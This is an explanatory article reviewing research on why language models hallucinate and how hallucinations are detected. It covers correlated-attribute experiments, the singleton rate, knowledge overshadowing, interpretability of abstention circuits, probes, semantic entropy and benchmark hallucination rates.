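| 0.6 | 60.2% | 398 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 98.01% | 20 | 20 |

A stronger correlation makes the guesses better on average, but it also carries the remaining errors past the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested whether real detectors fail in this way. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people, then on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of them. They then made new people by changing the middle names of 2,000 known ones, asked the models for birthplaces, and ran five kinds of detector on the answers. Three use output probabilities, one uses attention, and one is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

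Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most could not maintain reasonable precision. The models also became more likely to give the surname's assigned value for people who did not exist. The same decline appeared when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of web text and reworded biographies.

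This test counts every answer about a nonexistent person as a hallucination. At ρ = 0.9, however, a guess from the surname would be right for about nine in ten new people generated by the same program, so high confidence in it is reasonable. The detectors failed to tell recalled answers from inferred ones. A better detector may be able to, because a known person's name could leave some trace in the model that a new name doesn't. Telling correct inferences from wrong ones is harder. In the 200-city example, no detector could do it from the model alone, because the model doesn't contain the necessary information.

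### When a model learns to refuse

In the same study, Wang and colleagues examined refusal training, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about people it hasn't read about. They added examples of this reply to the question-and-answer training, then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The two groups had the same distribution of names, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing to answer whenever a name was unusual.

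As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Larger models did no better. A more detailed analysis of one mid-sized model showed that almost all the lost accuracy came from over-abstention. When asked about people in its training data, this model rarely gave a wrong attribute, but it often said "I don't know" when it should have been able to answer.

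The model would make both kinds of error if it treated people with the same surname alike. For a given surname, the correct response is the usual city in some training examples and a refusal in others, and the model has to use the rest of the name to tell them apart. When the surname already predicts the city well, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the details of each individual. The study doesn't establish that this mechanism causes the errors.

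Training the model to refuse questions about some attributes also did not make it refuse questions about the others. In another experiment, the researchers tied the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. One detector, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer, was almost perfect without this link but performed far worse when the link was strong. The model also refused fewer questions about unknown people. The misleading cue can therefore be the wording of a question, not only a fact about the person.

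### Why learning to generalize brings these errors

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that models which generalize well will make confident errors of this kind. They replace the language model with *kernel regression*, a simpler method that makes a prediction for a new point x by comparing it with the N training points:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + a_N k(x, x_N)

The function k measures how similar two points are, and training sets the weights a₁ to a_N. Each point lies on a sphere and has a label of +1 or −1. The sign of f(x) is the model's answer, and |f(x)| is the model's confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold τ.

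In some regions of the sphere, 99% of the points have the same label. These regions correspond to surnames that nearly determine a birthplace. Elsewhere the labels are coin flips, like birthdays, and a model can get them right only by memorizing them. For an unseen point in a region where 99% of labels are +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. In the coin-flip region it is zero. The outcome depends on how the model fits its training data:

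- **With a penalty on complexity**, f approaches these averages as the data grow. The model is confident about unseen points in the predictable regions, and it fails to memorize the coin-flip labels in its training data.
- **With a very narrow measure of similarity**, only nearly identical points count as similar. The model can memorize every training label and gives zero for almost any new point. Hallucinations are then trivial to detect, but the model has learned no patterns at all.
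- **With benign overfitting**, the model fits every training label exactly and still predicts well between the training points. Its average confidence about an unseen point in a predictable region approaches 0.98.

Wang and colleagues consider exact fitting the closest match to modern language models, which both memorize and generalize. With exact fitting, any threshold below 0.98 accepts essentially all guesses in the predictable regions, including the one in 100 that is wrong. A threshold between 0.98 and 1, which the theorem doesn't rule out, could in principle separate memorized labels from new guesses. But it would also reject the 99 in 100 guesses that are correct, so the model would gain nothing from having learned the pattern.

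The theorem is better established than its link to language models. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain training conditions, but real models have finite width and can change their measure of similarity as they learn. But Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on such data and found that detection became harder as the predictable regions grew. The theorem covers only detectors that apply a threshold to confidence.

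### Facts that appear once, and facts repeated on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) repeated some facts more often than others to test whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate, as the bound predicts. They counted a generated statement as a hallucination if it was not in their set of true facts.

The simplest models were *bigram* models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. After writing "drama", such a model picks a year from all the dramas in its training data, whatever film it has just named. It can therefore combine pieces of true records into a false one. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

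A rate of 50% doesn't contradict the bound, because calibration error also rose with the singleton rate in these models, and higher calibration error lowers the bound. Miao and Kearns did not use the bound to predict exact error rates, because the relationship varied too much between models and datasets. The experiment supports the predicted direction, but its models are far simpler than a chatbot.

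They then kept the singleton rate fixed and made the calibration worse on purpose. In a training set of 5,000 records, they counted the word pairs in 312 records one extra time. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, because the imbalance moved probability toward a small group of true records and away from uncertain combinations. Counting every record twice had no effect, because all the probabilities stayed the same.

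The researchers repeated the test on two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, transformer models with about 60 million to 770 million parameters. They fine-tuned these models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training cut hallucinations in the smaller T5 model by roughly 40%.

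The effect of repeating examples depended on when they were repeated and on the type of model. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10% in GPT-2 and made almost no difference to T5's final rate. Doing both gave no improvement in any of the four models. Most current chatbots use GPT-2's decoder-only design, so its smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much they would benefit.

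The 40% figure also applies to text that the model writes freely. Miao and Kearns tested recall by giving the model a person's name and asking it to complete a fact. After late repetition, the error rate on this task dipped slightly and then leveled off, whereas it kept falling in a model trained without the repetition. A model that writes mostly about facts it has seen often will make fewer false statements, but this helps little when a user asks about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

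Their result raises a question about removing duplicates from training data, since this can leave only one instance of a fact that appeared several times. But deduplication also limits memorization of particular passages and helps models generalize. Miao and Kearns leave open whether deliberate repetition would harm tasks such as arithmetic, where a model must learn a rule.

### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

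A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one was in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. In one of its examples, a model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" if "Happy New Year" is much more common in the training data than "Happy Groundhog Day". The researchers call this *overshadowing*, and they count the answer as a hallucination because it combines parts of two true statements into a false one.

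To measure it, they divide the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. If those rates were 38% and 95%, for instance, the relative hallucination rate would be 0.4. They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with the common statements outnumbering the rare ones by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The rate followed

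R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

where P is the ratio and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much to the rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1, since both multiply the ratio by five.

Overshadowing also increased as the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and as model size rose from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The same kind of formula described both effects. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of model size to larger models compressing information more efficiently, which favors common patterns over rare exceptions. But each model learned only a small artificial dataset, so the result doesn't show that larger chatbots make more factual errors overall.

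The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on ordinary English sentences about made-up facts. In one example, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all of them. The formulas fitted to random tokens predicted the hallucination rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8%. That is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on meaningless text, although the English datasets had only 1,980 examples per task.

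Overshadowing differs from the surname problem in that the prompt "Happy Groundhog" and the description of the event in Istanbul both contain enough information to determine the answer. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would make no errors on either, whereas in the 200-city example even a perfect learner would be wrong about one unseen person in ten. Better training or a different way of choosing words could therefore reduce overshadowing without more data.

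Zhang and colleagues tried a method that needs no further training. It hides words in the prompt one at a time to find those that have too little effect on the model's answer, then lowers the probability of answers the model would also give without those words. On their own synthetic test, this raised Mistral-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. The gain shrank as the training data became more imbalanced.

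They also give examples from widely used models. When a Qwen model was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. GPT-4o was asked about a cat that was already dead when it was put in Schrödinger's box. When the question was short, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive afterwards. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the usual version of the puzzle. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

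### From templates to released models

These experiments can establish causes, which tests of released models can't. When Wang and colleagues change only ρ, any change in detector performance must come from the correlation. But the error rates don't transfer to released models. In the artificial profiles, a person appears in 50 similar texts, and the surname is the only useful clue to an unseen attribute. Real text contains many weak clues and may mention a person anywhere from once to millions of times. The models in these studies also lack most of the post-training that chatbots receive. Even the direction of an effect can differ between models, as it did for T5 and GPT-2.

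Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Nobody can set ρ for these models, so they estimated how strong each association was from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the subject of a question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. A value near one means the two almost always appear together.

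Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as final. They sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. As overlap increased, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often, even when it was wrong. On the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the researchers could also run detectors that need access to a model's probabilities or internal activity. Every detector became less accurate as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

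This agrees with the controlled experiments, but it is weaker evidence because overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ. Two names may appear together in many articles because of a misleading association or because the answer is correct and well known. Questions with high overlap may also differ from the others in subject or difficulty, and the researchers could not hold these constant.

One of their examples shows how such an error might arise. The SimpleQA question is which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right answer (0.0099). Adve's name has very little overlap with either society.

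Wikipedia has an article about Adve, and Wang and colleagues think it highly likely that the model's training data included the correct fact. If so, a common association between a profession and a society outweighed a rare fact about one person, which is closer to overshadowing than to guessing about unseen people, as in the surname experiment.

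## Measurements inside models and across repeated answers

A chatbot's reply rarely shows whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. Researchers have looked for signs of guessing in the model's internal activity and in how its answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *feature* is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with one kind of input, such as the names of athletes. Finding that a feature is more active before wrong answers shows only a correlation. To test whether the feature affects the answer, researchers change it as the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

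### The "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers a question. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For a given prompt, they used the substitute to diagram which features strengthen or weaken others. The diagram is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

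One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology. They are active by default, before anything in the question counts for or against an answer.
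2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

With Batkin, the third step doesn't happen. Sports-related features still push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

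When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results fit the diagram. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, which fits the diagram less well.

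The circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but hasn't stored the fact in question. Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. Several "known" features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than in the Jordan prompt. Strongly inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

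These interventions are causal evidence, but they cover one model and a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity, which they take as a sign that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Not all models decline by default, either. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on names of varying obscurity and found that some models often declined, while others always produced a confident biography.

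### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three smaller open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities.

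The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The evidence described so far is correlational.

Ferrando and colleagues then *steered* the models, which means adding a multiple of a feature's pattern to the hidden state:

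new hidden state = old hidden state + α × feature direction

The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, it declined far fewer than usual. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the other two models.

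Steering also affected recall. In the smaller Gemma model, adding the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it, even when the name was familiar. The features came from Gemma before post-training, yet they changed the behavior of the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably reuses an existing mechanism.

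However, α was so large in these experiments that the added pattern was about twice the size of the hidden state. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests whether the feature matters at the values it takes on ordinary prompts. Che and Li first reproduced the steering result in the smaller Gemma model, where abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its normal range on 400 new questions, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

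They also exchanged feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on questions about unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from one of those questions into a question about a known entity reproduced only 12% of that difference, and this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

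Another test used pairs of names for the same thing, one common and one rare, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The hidden state therefore carries information that helps the model answer, but the known-entity feature does not account for it.

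A broader measure of familiarity had larger effects. Che and Li took the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities and swapped values along that direction. The table shows what share of the difference in abstention the swap produced or removed.

| Model | Reproduced in known-entity questions | Removed from unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
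| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, this information is almost enough to make the model abstain, but abstention barely depends on it at the point where the researchers changed it. Other parts of the model may carry the same information. Che and Li did not test Claude, but Lindsey and colleagues needed large interventions, so it is similarly unclear how much the features in Haiku's circuit affect the model under normal conditions.

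### Early pushes to answer and late pushes to abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible token. The researchers took the highest score of any token that begins an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention. A positive difference means that the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

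The unanswerable questions either have no definite answer or come with text that lacks the necessary information. The difference in scores was usually lower for these than for answerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. The study defines a hallucination as a substantive answer to an unanswerable question, so it doesn't cover false answers to answerable questions, such as when Dimitrova's birthday is.

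The researchers then searched for the components that influence this difference. They found a small group in every model, typically about 5% of the components. Those that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining tend to be in later ones, where they often fail to reverse the result. In this account, the model initially leans toward answering, whereas Haiku declines by default. Both accounts could be right, since the models, prompts and methods all differ.

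Interventions partly support the account. Amplifying the abstention components by moderate amounts reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the unsupported answers. Removing the components that favor answering unexpectedly switched many more decisions from abstaining to answering than the reverse. Describing these components as "favoring answers" is therefore too simple, since they evidently also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

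### Training a probe on hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is wrong. To train one, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each reply, and label it right or wrong. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights until wrong replies tend to get higher sums. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

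The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in a chat version of Gemma that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Such correlational results show that the hidden state contains information about errors, but not that the model uses it.

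Nguyen and colleagues give an example of information that models contain but don't use. They trained a small neural network on the activity of the components they had identified, and it classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with an average accuracy of 81.4%. Classifying the questions by whether the models themselves leaned toward answering or abstaining gave an accuracy of 69.2%.

A probe may detect recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 12,293 factual prompts and divided the false answers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B into two groups by how strongly each answer depended on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average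 for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

For instance, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together, which would be an associated error. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete the same sentence about her with "Portland", which would be an unassociated error. If a model wrongly gave Mila Dimitrova's birthplace as Bulgaria, the error would probably count as associated, because blocking her name would remove the clue it provides.

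In Llama, a probe on the last token's hidden state detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.63. In both models, the probability of the answer worked well for detecting unassociated errors but was useless for associated ones. These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' controlled experiments, in which probes and other detectors got worse as the surname became a better predictor.

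Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, where a user might least expect an error. They rose from 1% of Llama's answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to 14% for the most-viewed, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. The remaining 52% of answers about the most-viewed subjects were correct. Cheang and colleagues used the blocking test to define the groups, so some of the internal difference between them follows from that definition. But disrupting the hidden states directly, without blocking anything, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

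*Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, not the model that wrote the answer, and used them to detect statements that supplied documents did not support. A probe can therefore work even if the original model contains no sign of guessing. The study used one set of annotation rules to label both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned those rules.

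### Comparing the meanings of repeated answers

One method that needs no access to hidden states is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a measure of this agreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The measure is meant to detect *confabulations*, their term for false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

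Comparing the exact words would exaggerate disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The method therefore uses a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so puts them in the same group. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers s in it. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

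P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups c

Here x is the question. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for Mila Dimitrova's birthday. Three answers give 14 March in different words, two give 2 June, two give 9 October, and the other three each give a different date.

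| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 2 June | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 9 October | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Each of the three other dates | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The sum, counting the last row three times, is about 1.70. If all ten answers differed, it would reach its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. A system that declined whenever the entropy was above 1 would not give a birthday.

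Suppose that this Dimitrova was born in Canada and the model answers "Bulgaria" all ten times when asked for her country of birth. All the answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. It would also be 0 if the model gave the same ten answers for a Dimitrova who was born in Bulgaria. If the model gives "Bulgaria" a probability of 0.9, ten identical answers will occur about 35% of the time. Nine "Bulgaria" answers and one other would still give an entropy of only 0.33. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, which can result from either a correct memory or a pattern that is false in this case.

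Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both a probe on hidden states and entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. The researchers state that the method isn't suited to errors a model makes consistently.

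It also did poorly at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of about 0.53 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. One likely reason is that ten abstentions agree with each other as well as ten correct answers do.

### When the wrong answers agree

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors perform on stable errors. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

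| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the researchers defined these errors. They selected errors where the model's repeated answers agreed, but its answers to questions it gets right sometimes vary, so correct answers can have higher entropy than the errors. The drop for the probe is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

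The second model helps because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A second model would help less with errors caused by a pattern that both models have learned. For example, a model trained on similar text would probably also answer "Bulgaria" for the Canadian Dimitrova.

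Using a larger model doesn't seem to reduce self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which also affects agreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models in which a user can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

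C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems, and the median increase was 0.13. Since the weights and prompts were the same, this is good evidence that reasoning caused the increase in these two models. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct became 2.7 times rarer. The increase in C therefore doesn't imply that users should trust unanimous answers less when reasoning is on.

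Reasoning can also reverse what a confidence signal predicts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with reasoning on. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more confident answers more weight in a vote, across eight models and five sets of problems. None did significantly better than taking the most common answer.

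## Question tests on rare and non-existent subjects

Researchers can also study guessing from a model's answers alone. They ask it about subjects that the training data barely cover, or that don't exist, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The first large tests of this kind counted only the right answers.

### Accuracy and how often a subject appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. A program identified the people, places and things mentioned in each document. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third contained the answer and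 another 27% contained some useful information.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare subjects because fewer training documents cover them or only because the questions are harder. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did poorly on questions that had few. The number of relevant documents therefore causes at least part of the difference in accuracy.

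In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity more simply, by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They generated PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, and a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters correctly answered 16%. Size made little difference on these questions and helped mainly on popular subjects.

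Accuracy also depended on the type of question. It generally rose with popularity for questions about a film's director, but for questions about a subject's country it was high even for obscure subjects and showed no such trend. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in names, as in the question about Mila Dimitrova's country of birth. A correct answer to such a question therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the fact.

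Cheang and colleagues found that the link between popularity and accuracy also held for the newer Llama 3 8B, but other parts of the early work apply less well to newer models. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending the line suggested that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the relevant text in front of them. But the line describes one family of models trained on the same data, so it is a weak basis for predicting how much models trained on other data or by other methods would know. The leading models now answer most questions correctly in a test designed to be difficult.

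The early tests did not measure how often chatbots declined to answer, so a score of 19% could mean that the model answered the other 81% of questions wrongly or that it declined some of them.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. Models must answer using only the knowledge stored in their parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

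The test doesn't sort questions by how rare their subjects are. But version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy for current models, so it concentrates on areas where models often lack the answer. It reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero.
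- **Hallucination rate** is incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted). In other words, it is the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer.

A hallucination here is a false answer, since there are no documents to contradict.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between these figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each.

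The next table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models on 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 600 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 58 |
| Invented weak model | 200 | 320 | 480 | 40% | −12 |

The weak model has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but makes nearly three times as many false statements. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and the weak model has far more of those. A user who wants to know how often an answer is wrong needs the number of wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers. This share is 13% for Fable 5.2 (120 of 910) and under 3% for the cautious model.

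Gemini 4's exact position also depends on both properties. Fable 5.2 holds the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64) at different effort settings. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy above about 66% would score higher than 64. The two Gemini models must therefore have accuracies no higher than about 66%, at least 13 points behind Fable 5.2. Some of this gap may be due to caution rather than missing knowledge, because a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure also withholds some correct answers.

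### How the two properties change between models

Successive versions of a model can gain knowledge and guess more at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the first version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with those of version 1.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly:

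- Fable 5: 0.636 × 34.6% = 22.0%
- Fable 5.1: 0.726 × 32.8% = 23.8%

Right and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed at about 43. The results would look better judged by accuracy alone but worse judged by the hallucination rate alone.

Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. More guessing alone would have lowered the score, so Opus 5 must also have answered more questions correctly.

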